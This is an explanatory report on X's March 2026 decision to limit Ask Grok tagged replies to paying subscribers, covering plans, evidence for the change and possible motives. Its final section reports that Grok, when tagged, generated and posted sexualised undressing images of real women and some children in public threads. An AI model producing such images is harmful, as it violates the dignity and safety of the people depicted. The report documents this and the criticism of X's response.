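# X's March 2026 decision to limit Ask Grok replies to paying subscribers

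## Grok, the @grok tag and X's paid plans

In March 2026 the social network X limited Ask Grok, which lets users question the chatbot Grok in public posts, to paying subscribers. Before that, anyone with an account could write "@grok" and a question under a post, and Grok would answer in the same thread. From 12 March, people without a Premium or Premium+ subscription got a notice asking them to subscribe instead, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). Ask Grok had been running for almost exactly a year by then.

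### Grok and its makers

Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the likely next word, which it does repeatedly to write an answer. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, released the first version that November. X describes Grok on its help page as a humorous assistant with "a dash of rebellion", inspired by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and by JARVIS, the computer butler in the *Iron Man* films. X also warns there that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

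The model behind Grok has changed several times. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, shortly before tagging began, followed by Grok 4 in July and Grok 4.1 in November. Most research on Grok's public replies covers particular months of 2025, so its findings may not hold for later models. The model that non-paying users lost access to in March 2026 was probably newer than the one that answered them a year earlier.

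X also changed owners twice between the launch of tagging and its restriction. When Musk launched tagging on 7 March 2025, X and xAI, the maker of Grok, were separate companies, both under his control. On 28 March he announced that xAI had bought X in an exchange of shares. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then took over xAI on 2 February 2026, a little over five weeks before X restricted tagging. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion at $250 billion.

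The company was still called xAI at that point, and reports and studies from the time use that name. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October. Since August 2026 it has offered Grok Bot, a set of software agents that sign into apps and websites to do work there. Grok Bot is separate from the @grok account that answers questions on X.

### Who could use Grok, from 2023 to early 2026

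X first offered Grok in November 2023 to a selected group of paying subscribers, and in early 2024 only its most expensive plan included the chatbot. In *A Look at X Premium+*, Guevara (2024) describes signing up for that plan at $16 a month and looking forward to trying Grok. X extended Grok to its $8 Premium plan at the end of March 2024, a change covered in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk has made Grok more widely available*. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Comes to X Chat*, X gave non-paying users access in December 2024 but capped how much they could ask.

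From then on, X charged more for higher limits and early access than for access to Grok itself. It raised the price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month within hours of Grok 3's presentation in February 2025. Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* lists up to 100 prompts and 100 images every two hours for subscribers. Non-paying users also received Grok 3 three days after its launch, under an offer that the company described as short-term but never withdrew.

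All of this concerned a private chat. Public tagging began on 7 March 2025, when Musk posted, "Ask @grok is now live. Just reply to a post with @grok!" (quoted in King of Computer Media, *Grok launches new feature Ask Grok*, 2025). The post does not mention subscriptions. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 tagged requests and their replies, also dates Grok's arrival in X's public threads to 7 March.

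*Grok in the Wild*, the other large study of how people used the tag, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, gives a later date. It reports that xAI opened tagging to all users only in early August 2025, and held non-paying users to tighter limits whose size the company did not disclose. If so, non-paying users had the tag for about seven months before they lost it, rather than a year.

The August date seems to come from confusing the tag with the model. Mei and colleagues take it from a news article whose title is about "limited" free access to Grok 4. Social Media Today quotes xAI's announcement that month that "Grok 4 is now free for all users worldwide", which was followed by an explanation of two chat settings, Auto and Expert. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI opens Grok 4 access to free tier* (2025) also reports that the model, which had required a subscription, became free with usage caps. In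 their discussion of limitations, Mei and colleagues also write that users had been able to call Grok on X for "a few months" before data collection began on 15 August, which fits a start in March but not in early August.

Launch-day coverage also suggests that non-paying users could tag Grok from March 2025. heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, a German report from 7 March 2025, describes "X users" tagging Grok, without limiting this to subscribers. It adds that premium users could apparently call up extra personalities in public conversations, such as the deliberately offensive "Unhinged" mode, a distinction that would be odd if tagging itself had required a subscription. Indicator reports that 447,083 posts asked the bot for a fact-check between March and September 2025, but this figure doesn't settle the question alone, because subscribers could in principle have written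 the early ones. Musk's post is the closest thing to an official statement, and it only implies the terms for non-paying users. Still, March 2025 is much better supported than the alternative date. The tighter limits that Mei and colleagues mention may well have existed all along.

X limited image requests made through the @grok tag to paying users two months before it limited written answers. Users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and xAI restricted image generation and editing after wide condemnation. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that from 9 January 2026, Grok's replies on X said that users needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. The standalone Grok app still made images for non-paying users.

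### What happens when someone tags Grok

A user who sees a surprising claim in a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" Bobek and colleagues call the post with the claim the "target" and the user's question the "prompt". About four in five of the requests in their sample were replies of this kind. In the rest, the user tagged Grok in a new post instead of replying to one.

Mentioning @grok triggers the software behind the account, which has to work out what "this" refers to. King of Computer Media reproduced an exchange from the first day in which a user asked only whether a post about the new function was true, and the reply confirmed that users could now tag Grok under posts. The question contained no claim, so the model must have received the surrounding conversation along with it. Grok can also work from pictures. When someone tagged it under a photograph of a cartoon character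 in a pink shirt, the reply identified him as Vegeta, from the series *Dragon Ball*, and explained the shirt.

X says the model itself then determines whether to search public X posts and the web before it answers or to rely on its training. The Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* also describes answers that draw on both X posts and the wider internet. SpaceXAI's standing instructions also shape the answer, and the company publishes instructions for the @grok account in an open code repository. Mei and colleagues think publishing instructions is not enough, and ask for a more systematic description of the model's views and behaviour.

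The @grok account then posts its answer under the question, typically within about a minute. Mei and colleagues found that it replied to roughly 62% of requests. People can like, repost or argue with the answer as they can with any other post, though most answers reached very few readers. Mei and colleagues also checked a number of Grok replies that had vanished within 48 hours and found that the user's request was gone too in most cases.

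Grok may be an unreliable source on how Grok works. The chatbot had stated that a user could continue a public conversation by replying again without a second tag, but heise got no answer when it tried this in a small test on launch day.

X offers two other ways to put a question to Grok, and neither leaves a public trace in the thread. The Grok tab is a private chat window, which users open with an icon in the navigation bar of the app or website. There is also a button at the top right of each post, which, as Mei and colleagues explain, requests an explanation of that post and opens a chat on the user's own screen. (X attaches the words "Ask Grok" to a further function, a long press on a private message that sends it to the chatbot. That has nothing to do with tagging.)

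The tab or the button may work as well as the tag for someone who only wants to know whether a photograph is genuine, but not for someone in the middle of an argument. Mei and colleagues found that many users called Grok into disputes, either to back their side or to decide between two people, and an answer that only one person can see is not much use for either purpose. The tag also saved users from copying a post, its images and the replies around it into another window.

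### The plans of March 2026 and the check mark

X had three paid plans when it restricted the tag. MacRumors' *X Moves X Pro Behind $40/Month Premium+ Paywall With No Notice* (2026) confirms that Premium cost $8 and Premium+ cost $40 in March 2026. The remaining figures below come from X's subscription page in July 2026. They were probably the same in March, since Guevara had found the same prices for Basic and Premium two years earlier.

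| Plan | Per month | Per year | Blue check mark | Ads in the main timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | No | All |
| Basic | $3 | $32 | No | All |
| Premium | $8 | $84 | Yes, after review | About half |
| Premium+ | $40 | $395 | Yes, after review | Almost none |

These are starting prices on the web. Local prices vary, and subscriptions through the iPhone and Android apps cost more because Apple and Google charge fees. Basic subscribers pay X every month, but the notice that Grok posted in March 2026 named only Premium and Premium+ as plans that included the tag.

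The company once gave the blue check mark to accounts it had found to be active, notable and authentic, but now gives it mainly to Premium and Premium+ subscribers. A subscriber's account also needs a display name, a profile photo and a confirmed phone number, and X reviews it before adding the mark, which can take several business days. Organisations have a gold mark and can give their affiliated accounts a blue one. Government bodies and officials have a gray mark.

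Researchers who study X cannot see who pays, so they often use the checkmark as a stand-in and refer to "verified accounts". This measure is usable but has known errors. Basic subscribers pay but have no checkmark. Premium subscribers who change their profile photo lose the checkmark until X reviews the account again, and someone with an affiliated account may have one without buying a subscription.

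X's plan names have changed since March 2026. On 12 October 2026 the company introduced a new set of plans, described in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), which bundle X with Grok and the programming tool Cursor. The $8 plan with a check mark is now called Plus, and "Premium" costs $30 a month. Existing subscribers may keep their old plan at its old price. "Premium" therefore means the $8 plan in a report from March 2026, but may mean the $30 plan in one from November.

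### Community Notes

X already had a public fact-checking system before users could tag Grok, and it has always been free for readers. Volunteer contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading or lacking context, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate each note as helpful or unhelpful. X's software uses contributors' past ratings to estimate who tends to agree with whom, and it shows a note to everyone under the post only when people who usually disagree have both found it helpful. A note that only one political camp likes stays out of general view, however many ratings it gets. This rule helps prevent one side from controlling which notes appear, but it takes time and leaves many notes unseen. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of posts that users had asked Grok about, found that contributors had written at least one note on 4,565 of the posts, but only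 968 of those posts displayed a note when the researchers collected their data.

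## What X closed in March 2026 and what has applied since

X began refusing tagged requests from non-paying users on or about Thursday, 12 March 2026. The date comes from Pluboard, which reported that the change "appears to have taken effect on Thursday" and cited no official source. Later coverage is consistent with that date. On Monday, 16 March, Hüseynzadə (2026), in *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X*, told readers in Azerbaijan that only Premium and Premium+ subscribers could still question Grok under posts. Landymore's Futurism article, *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, puts the start in the previous week, which almost certainly means the week of 9 March because Newser summarised the article on 17 March.

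It is less clear whether X switched everyone over at the same time. Pluboard gives the subscription prices in Nigerian naira, and an Indian business channel also relayed news of the change, so X was probably not running a trial in a single country. But the reports are short and may be based on the same few user posts.

### What the notice closed

Non-paying users who tagged Grok now received a notice instead of an answer. It read "Ask Grok is currently available to Premium and Premium+ subscribers only", followed by a link to subscribe and "unlock this feature". Landymore describes the same notice several days later.

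The reports differ a little on what "Ask Grok" covered. Pluboard describes the loss of a function inside conversation threads, where a user tags Grok in a reply. Landymore writes more broadly of questions that non-paying users asked in posts. The difference matters because roughly one in five tagged requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample opened a new post instead of replying to one. The notice made no exception for new posts, so X probably closed both replies and new posts to non-paying users' requests.

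Pluboard and Gogoi, in *X Restricts Access To 'Ask Grok' to Premium Users*, both report that non-paying users could still ask Grok questions privately, within limits, in the Grok tab or on Grok's own website. The table covers only written answers because X had already limited image requests through the tag in January.

| Who asks, and where | Before 12 March 2026 | From 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
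| Non-paying user, by tag | Answer, probably within limits | Notice to subscribe |
| Basic subscriber, by tag | Answer | Notice to subscribe, going by its wording |
| Premium or Premium+ subscriber, by tag | Answer | Answer |
| Non-paying user, in the Grok tab or on Grok's website | Answer, within limits | Answer, within limits |

The entry for Basic subscribers is based only on the wording of the notice. None of the March reports mentions the $3 plan. If X applied the notice as written, Basic subscribers also lost the ability to tag Grok for a reply, and had to upgrade to Premium for another $5 a month to get it back.

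Anyone who subscribed mainly for the tag also took the risk that X would reopen it to everyone a month later, or withdraw it altogether, without owing them a refund. X refunds subscriptions only when the law requires it or the customer is moving to a higher plan. As of July 2026, its FAQ on paid plans applied this rule even where a feature becomes "temporarily or permanently unavailable".

Non-paying users could no longer ask Grok their own questions in replies, but they could presumably still read its answers to other people. A Grok reply is an ordinary public post, and none of the reports mentions a new limit on who could see one.

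A subscription did not guarantee an answer either. *Grok not replying on X* (2026), a troubleshooting guide from 12 January, lists several reasons for silence that have nothing to do with payment. Like any other account on X, @grok cannot see or answer posts from private accounts it does not follow, and it does not follow ordinary users. It also cannot reply to a post whose author has restricted replies to a group that excludes it, and it does not answer users who have blocked it. Grok may also stop answering in a very long thread or when its servers are overloaded. The guide predates the restriction, but there is no sign that these obstacles went away in March. The notice is therefore much better evidence of the paywall than an unanswered tag.

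### Who confirmed the change

Pluboard and Landymore write that the change happened "quietly". Gogoi writes that X "announced" it, but the only confirmation he or she quotes is a Grok reply that the Indian channel CNBC TV18 had reposted. Gogoi's article reads like a press release, with phrases such as "unparalleled value to its elite users", but it cites no press release and names nobody at the company.

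Pluboard quotes a reply in which Grok told a user "Yes, that's correct" and added that only Premium and Premium+ subscribers could now summon it in thread replies. This is evidently the same reply that the other article quotes, with two words in a different order, so the two articles do not confirm each other.

A reply like this is weak evidence of company policy, even though it comes from a company account and concerns the company's own product. A language model learns from text that existed before its training ended, and the model answering in March 2026 was almost certainly trained before X made this change. It could have learned of the restriction in only a few ways. The company might have added it to Grok's standing instructions, which would make the reply fairly reliable, but nothing in either article suggests this. Grok might also have searched X and found complaints from users who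 had just received the notice. Or it might have relied on the user's own post, because the model receives the conversation along with the question. "Yes, that's correct" suggests that the user had already stated the change and was asking Grok to agree. In the last two cases the reply only repeats what users were already saying, and a news report that quotes it as confirmation makes a rumour look like a company statement.

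Grok had been wrong about its own workings before, as heise's launch-day test showed. X uses a separate chatbot to answer subscribers' questions about their plans. It warns that this chatbot "may provide inaccurate information in some instances", tells people to use it at their own risk, and accepts no liability for losses. Since X does not vouch for a chatbot built to explain subscriptions, it is unlikely to intend a passing remark by Grok as policy.

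The January limit on images shows how such a remark can describe a real rule but overstate how widely it applies. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, writes that Grok "announced via X" that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". That was true of requests made through the tag, and the troubleshooting guide from three days later describes the same rule. But Bloomberg reported that the limit did not cover the standalone Grok app, so anyone relying only on Grok's statement would have thought they had lost a feature they could still use there.

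This doesn't cast doubt on the March restriction itself. The notice is much better evidence than the reply, even though both came from the same account. Its standard wording and subscription link suggest that someone at the company wrote it in advance. Users also received it instead of the answers they had asked for, so they could see that they were no longer getting answers, whatever Grok might have written about the restriction.

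None of the March reports quotes X, xAI, Musk or Nikita Bier, X's head of product, on the change. Musk himself had announced the launch of tagging a year earlier. He was speaking publicly about xAI in the week of the restriction, but Landymore quotes him only on rebuilding the company and on Grok's weakness in coding. Musk or Bier may have explained the decision in a post that these reports don't mention.

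The June 2026 version of X's help page on Grok describes the chatbot as available to X users wherever X operates and directs them to the icon in the navigation bar. It does not mention tagging, so it contains neither the old rule nor the new one. The July FAQ on paid plans does not mention Ask Grok either, though it refers readers to another page for the complete list of features.

The *FAQ* from xAI, Grok's maker, was last updated on 6 July 2026 and covers free use of Grok's chat and voice functions but not tagging. It says xAI provides Grok within X but has no "operational oversight of X's service", and it sends people with problems on X to X's help centre or the @premium account. But X offers support by direct message only to subscribers. A non-paying user who wanted to know why Grok had stopped answering would be left with the help centre, where the page on Grok does not discuss tagging.

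### From a full block to a limit at busy times

By October 2026, X seems to have been turning non-paying users away only some of the time. The evidence is a footnote in *Fact-check?*, dated 14 October, in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and Patrick Warren of Clemson University write that replies are limited to X Premium subscribers "at times of high demand". On this account, non-paying users who tag Grok get an answer in quiet hours but may not during a major news event. The March reports describe a much stricter rule, and none of them mentions demand.

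The footnote gives no source and does not state when the rule began, what level of demand triggers it, or how many hours a day it applies. Wack and Warren mention the restriction only to point out that it did not affect their own data, which consist of fact-checking requests from January and February 2026.

Even that point is slightly ambiguous. According to the footnote, there was no restriction when the researchers "collected" their data, which could mean the start of the year, when the requests were posted, or August, when the researchers were still retrieving threads. They almost certainly mean January and February, since their sample depends on who could ask Grok a question at the time. If they meant August, X would have lifted the restriction completely by the summer and brought it back in a weaker form by October, and there is no other evidence of that.

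Two plausible explanations would reconcile the footnote with the March reports. X may have started with a full block and relaxed it within the next seven months, or the limit may have depended on demand from the beginning, and the people who hit it in March happened to be asking at busy times. The word "currently" in the notice fits either explanation. A later relaxation seems more likely, because the notice included no hint that trying again later might help, and Landymore was still describing a complete cutoff several days after Pluboard's report. But the case is not strong, because Landymore does not mention testing the tag at different times of day.

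A notice from the spring shows that the company was already giving paying users priority elsewhere. *Why Grok shows “High Demand” and how to fix it* (2026), a guide dated 24 April, reproduces the notice, which said that Grok was "under heavy usage right now" and that users should upgrade "for priority access". According to the guide, it appeared when too many people were using Grok at once, or when a user's plan did not allow Grok to process the request immediately. It came with an offer to try SuperGrok, a Grok subscription that the company sold separately from X's plans. This suggests that the notice belonged to the private chat and not to tagging, which the guide does not discuss.

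The April message makes the footnote more believable, since the company could easily have applied the same approach to tags. But the researchers could also have confused the two, because both use the phrase "high demand" and the researchers do not explain where they got it. Still, they had good reason to check who could tag Grok, as their whole study depends on tagged requests. Their footnote is the best available description of the rule in late 2026.

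Someone could easily test it by tagging Grok from a non-paying account at different hours over a few weeks, while a subscriber tags it under the same posts. The subscriber's requests would help distinguish the paywall from ordinary failures, such as overloaded servers or restricted replies. Neither the March reports nor *Fact-check?* includes such a test.

The footnote also doesn't make clear whether it covers Basic subscribers. Wack and Warren write of "X Premium subscribers", but X uses "X Premium" both for its three older plans together, including Basic, and for the $8 middle plan alone. The March notice was more exact because it named Premium and Premium+ separately.

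### The plans of October 2026 and the tag

X's subscription plans had also changed by the time the footnote appeared. On 12 October SpaceXSI opened The X Subscription, its bundle of X, Grok and Cursor, to new customers, with a rollout to all countries over the following days. The table combines details from the announcement and the late-November version of xAI's *Pricing*, which compares the plans.

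| Plan | Per month | Included AI use | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | Posting, replying and following on X; some use of Grok's chat |
| Plus | $8 | Base amount | Check mark, fewer ads, creator tools, Cursor |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | Grok Bot, newest Grok models, no ads on most of X |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Priority access at peak times, faster replies, longer videos |
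| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Everything in Super |

Each paid plan includes a weekly allowance of AI use. A long coding task uses far more of it than a chat message. Subscribers who run out can wait for the next week or pay for more. SpaceXSI lists the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X, and Cursor as places where people can use the allowance on Grok's models. It does not list tagging, so a tagged request may not count towards the allowance.

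Neither the announcement nor the price comparison states which plan lets subscribers tag Grok. The March notice no longer makes this clear, because "Premium" is now the name of the $30 plan.

Plus most likely includes Ask Grok replies. It has the same $8 price, check mark and reduced advertising as the old Premium, while SpaceXSI describes the new Premium as including the benefits of the old Premium+. X also does not advertise the replies as a benefit of the $30 plan, though they would be an obvious selling point if it had moved them there.

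However, the comparison lists "Priority access at peak times" as a benefit that begins with Super, at $100 a month. Even if X restricts the tag only when demand is high, this probably does not mean that Plus and Premium subscribers also lose it at those times. The line appears among AI features such as longer videos and faster replies, and otherwise X would be requiring a $100 plan for something that cost $8 in March. But xAI does not define "priority access", so the text alone does not rule it out.

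People who already had a subscription are in a clearer position because SpaceXSI lets them keep their old plan's features. For old Premium and Premium+ subscribers, those features should include the tag. They can also switch plans and get a refund for the unused part of the old one. An old Premium subscriber who moves to Plus would still pay $8, but X's notice had linked the tag to Premium, and the description of Plus does not mention it.

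The cheapest paid plan for new customers is now $8, because the new range has no equivalent of the $3 Basic plan. The Free plan still includes daily access to Grok, the private option that X left open in March. The price comparison also lists replying to posts among the plan's features, but it doesn't show whether Grok will answer when tagged in a reply.

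## Why X may have limited the tag: cost, revenue and abuse

X does not appear to have given a reason for limiting the tag. There was none in its notice telling non-paying users to subscribe, or in the Grok reply that some reports treated as confirmation. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the company's accounts, other changes it made that spring, and later remarks about other products.

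X may have limited the tag to cut the cost of replies, to sell more subscriptions, to reduce abuse, or for more than one of these reasons. Limited computing capacity and a push for subscriptions together fit the evidence best. The case that X wanted to reduce abuse is weaker, even though abuse clearly prompted the January limit on image requests.

### Cost and computing capacity

Each tagged request takes up time on expensive data-centre chips, especially when Grok also has to process pictures or search results. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company went public in June, a request that triggers extra reasoning can take much more processing than the finished answer suggests. X may earn something from the ads that non-paying users see while reading the thread, but it would have shown them many of those ads anyway.

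The filing also contains the best available figures on xAI's finances, but they cover SpaceX's whole AI segment. That segment combines xAI with X, so its revenue includes X's advertising and subscriptions.

| SpaceX's AI segment, $ millions | 2025 | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| Cost of revenue | 2,178 | 451 | 456 |
| Research and development | 5,064 | 908 | 2,379 |
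| Selling, general and administrative | 1,827 | 300 | 463 |
| Operating loss | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |

(The losses also reflect small restructuring items, except in 2025 as a whole, when these came to $487 million.)

The segment's operating loss in 2025 was almost twice its revenue, so the company had good reason to look for savings. But answering users probably accounted for only a small part of the loss. Most of the spending went on research and development, which includes training Grok and the data centres used for training. The cost of running the service for users should mainly appear under cost of revenue, along with payments to creators and card-processing fees. Cost of revenue totalled $456 million in the first quarter of 2026. Even without that expense, the segment would have lost about $2 billion in the quarter.

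Cost of revenue had also risen by just $5 million between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Users could tag Grok only in the last three and a half weeks of the earlier quarter, whereas non-paying users could do so for ten weeks of the later one, when the habit was well established. SpaceX attributes the change in cost to higher payments to creators and other partners, higher payment fees and lower amortization, the gradual write-off of acquired technology. These three items cancel out, so the cost of answering users is unlikely to have surged.

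This is not conclusive, because SpaceX uses the same infrastructure to train and run Grok and has to decide how to divide the cost between the two. Depreciation on its AI chips rose by $908 million over the same period, and SpaceX recorded all of it under research and development. It may have used some of those chips part of the time to answer questions on X. The accounts don't separate tagged replies from Grok's other work, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much X saved by limiting them.

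A shortage of capacity is a more plausible reason for the limit than the total cost. A company may be able to afford each answer and still not have enough servers when everyone asks at once. Grok was growing quickly. SpaceX counted 89 million monthly users of its AI features at the end of December 2025 and 117 million at the end of March 2026, an increase of almost a third.

Around 21 April, errors such as "high demand" and "can't connect" became widespread on both Grok's website and X, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Grok Users Report Ongoing Connection Errors Amid High Demand* (2026). One user reported having no access at any hour for three days. xAI's status page still showed the service as fully operational, and the company offered no explanation. Grok's replies attributed the errors to rapid growth, but as with its statement about the paywall, it may only have been repeating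 what users were posting.

Many users suspected that xAI was creating the errors to sell subscriptions, but the Fort Worth Star-Telegram found no evidence of this. An ordinary overload seems more likely, since errors that last for days are unlikely to persuade people to subscribe. The failures came about six weeks after X restricted the tag, so they are not evidence that the servers were overloaded in March. If the cause was an overload, closing the tag to non-paying users had not freed enough capacity to prevent it.

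By October, X seems to have been denying tagged replies to non-paying users only when demand was high, which also suggests that limited capacity was a reason for the rule. If X had only wanted to sell subscriptions, it would have had little reason to restore their access when demand was low. A rule against abuse would not depend on demand either.

However, SpaceX rented out a great deal of computing power that spring. Social Media Today reports that Anthropic, the xAI competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $15 billion a year for access to xAI's Colossus data centres. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes this as making money from "dormant capacity". If so, xAI had many unused chips, and a simple hardware shortage cannot explain why it turned users away.

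The two accounts may still be compatible. Engineers have to set up chips bought for training before they can be used to generate public replies, and xAI may have had idle machines in one place and overloaded ones in another. After the deal, using a chip for free replies also meant giving up the rent another company would pay for it. But the lost rent would explain why X kept the restriction better than why it introduced it, unless the two companies were already negotiating in March.

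The clearest statement about cost from anyone at the company is about a different product, Grok Bot. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reports that Musk wrote on 1 November 2026 that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Subscribers had been using up their weekly allowance within days. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* presents the remark as confirmation that the company had deliberately reduced their limits.

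Musk made the remark almost eight months after X restricted the tag. Grok Bot's software agents can work on a task for a long time, while a tagged request produces one short post, so the costs of the two services are hardly comparable. Grok Bot users also pay at least $30 a month, and there were 800,000 of them in early October. Musk has not disclosed what they cost the company or how much revenue they bring in. At most, his remark shows that the company will cut a popular service without warning when it considers the costs too high, which makes it slightly more plausible that it did so in March.

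The company's finances have improved since then. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by computing leases and the purchase of Cursor. That is more than twice the segment's revenue for all of 2025. If X did relax the rule between March and October, it did so when it had less need to save money, although nothing directly connects the two.

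### Revenue and the other cuts of March 2026

X may also have restricted the tag in order to sell subscriptions. Someone who has used a free feature every day for a year may well be willing to pay $8 when a notice with a payment link appears in the middle of an argument.

In its filing, SpaceX writes that it is "focused on converting a greater portion of our user base into paying subscribers" and lists "exclusive features" among the benefits of a subscription. By Social Media Today's calculation, fewer than 1% of X's users paid for one of its plans in March. X also needed the money more than it once had. It sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, down from about $4 billion in 2022, the year Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. Advertising made up about 90% of its $4.4 billion in revenue that year.

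Subscriptions became even more important in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $177 million from a year earlier, while advertising revenue fell by $100 million, which SpaceX attributes to a rebuild of its advertising system. Without the increase in subscription revenue, the AI segment's revenue would have fallen.

Restricting the tag was unlikely to bring in much revenue by itself. Another 100,000 Premium subscribers at $8 a month would add $9.6 million a year before app-store fees, or about 0.3% of what the segment earned in 2025. X had 4.4 million subscribers at the end of March, up from 4.1 million three months earlier, but the restriction was in force for less than three weeks of that quarter. Subscriptions to Grok's own plans grew much faster, from about 0.9 million to 1.9 million, partly because the later figure includes a new plan, SuperGrok Lite.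 The March notice did not list those plans as a way to get the tag back, so their growth is weak evidence of whether the restriction worked.

The company made two other cuts within the next two weeks. Around 19 March, non-paying users lost access to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, which had given them a free daily allowance. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* quotes one user who asked Musk whether he was losing money. Others reported seeing a request to upgrade even on new accounts, before they had made any images.

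The evidence about motives is better for the Grok Imagine restriction than for the tag limit, because someone at xAI commented on it. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reproduces a post by the account X Daily News saying that the company cited user growth and that an employee confirmed the tool would be for paying users only "in the near term". Musk had said earlier that free access would not last. A temporary restriction in response to growth sounds more like a way to manage limited capacity than a way to sell subscriptions.

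According to CTech, paying subscribers complained that xAI had cut their quotas too, by as much as 80%, to roughly ten videos every eight hours. These figures are users' estimates from X and Reddit, and the company did not confirm them. If they are even roughly right, revenue cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that only wanted to sell subscriptions would not make them worse in the same week. But video takes far more computing than text, so xAI may have been short of capacity for Imagine and restricted the tag for different reasons.

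The other cut is hard to explain except by revenue. On 26 March X moved X Pro, formerly TweetDeck, from the $8 plan to the $40 plan. X Pro shows several feeds side by side in a browser, which does not require a language model, and nobody had accused its users of abuse. MacRumors reports that subscribers on the $8 plan lost access without notice.

These changes make it more plausible that revenue played a part in restricting the tag. As with X Pro, X removed a popular feature without warning, offered it again on a more expensive plan and did not explain why. However, different teams may have made the three decisions for different reasons.

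Landymore attributes the restriction to Musk's "desperation" and connects it with SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public. On this reading, Musk was tidying up xAI before investors examined it. Most of its cofounders had left, he had ordered another round of layoffs, and he had just said the company "was not built right first time around". A free feature that earned no direct income would have been an obvious thing to cut. Landymore also suggests that the feature may have been restricted because xAI was turning towards coding tools, which companies will pay for and where Musk admitted Grok was behind.

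This is an inference by Landymore, a commentator, who words much of it cautiously. He cites no document or employee connecting the tag with the share sale or with coding. SpaceX went public in June and completed its purchase of Cursor in August, which confirms the part of his account that says the company was preparing a share sale and wanted to sell coding tools. Neither event shows that those plans had anything to do with Ask Grok.

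The share sale could even have been a reason to keep the tag free. SpaceX's filing gives investors the number of paying subscribers at the end of March, which a paywall might raise, and the number of people using Grok, which a paywall might lower. The company presented both as strengths. It also told investors that X is a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products, and free tagging was one of the most visible ways X distributed Grok.

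The main argument against the revenue explanation is this loss of publicity. Landymore himself points out that "@Grok is this true?" became a meme well beyond X and must have introduced many people to the chatbot. Each reply also showed Grok to people who had not asked for it. Landymore adds that the tag let users bring Grok into political disputes, which mattered to Musk because he wanted an alternative to the mainstream media.

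X kept some of that publicity, because subscribers could still tag Grok and other people could presumably still read the answers. The publicity also mattered less than when tagging began, since Grok already had over 100 million monthly users. The company may have judged that most people on X now knew what Grok was, and that a paywall would bring in more from regular users than X would lose by attracting fewer new ones. That would be reasonable, but there is no evidence that the company reasoned this way.

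### Abuse and the image limit of January 2026

X had already put one use of the tag behind a paywall after widespread abuse. In December 2025, xAI updated Grok's image feature, and users began replying to photographs of women, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results in the same public thread, where the person in the photograph could see them.

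Over 24 hours in early January, Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the images that the @grok account posted. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports her estimate of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, which made up 85% of all the images Grok posted. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. Grok also made and published each image in one step on X, and the other sites had no equivalent of X's audience.

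Governments reacted within days. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, called the images "disgraceful" and indicated he was open to banning X. Regulators in India, Malaysia and France opened inquiries, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

X limited image requests made through the tag to paying subscribers on 9 January, apparently because subscribers have a payment card on file and the company or the police could identify them more easily. But Bloomberg and Tech Brew reported that non-paying users could still make the same kind of image in other ways on X and in the standalone Grok app. People found these workarounds within hours. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky" and described it as an attempt to make money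 from the scandal.

Officials and victims considered it inadequate. The British prime minister's spokesperson said it merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", and the government called the move insulting to victims. Nolan also quotes Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, who doubted that requiring payment would deter or identify offenders, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also objected that identifying offenders afterwards does not stop the model from making the image.

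Users had altered photographs from the profile of Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She said some of the altered images made her look like a minor. She told Nolan that the new rule would not affect many of the accounts targeting her because they were already verified, and called the rule "a money grab". She also said that X removed her paid status after she complained and did not refund her $8. When Nolan asked about the restriction, an X representative said the company was "looking into" it, and xAI sent its automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

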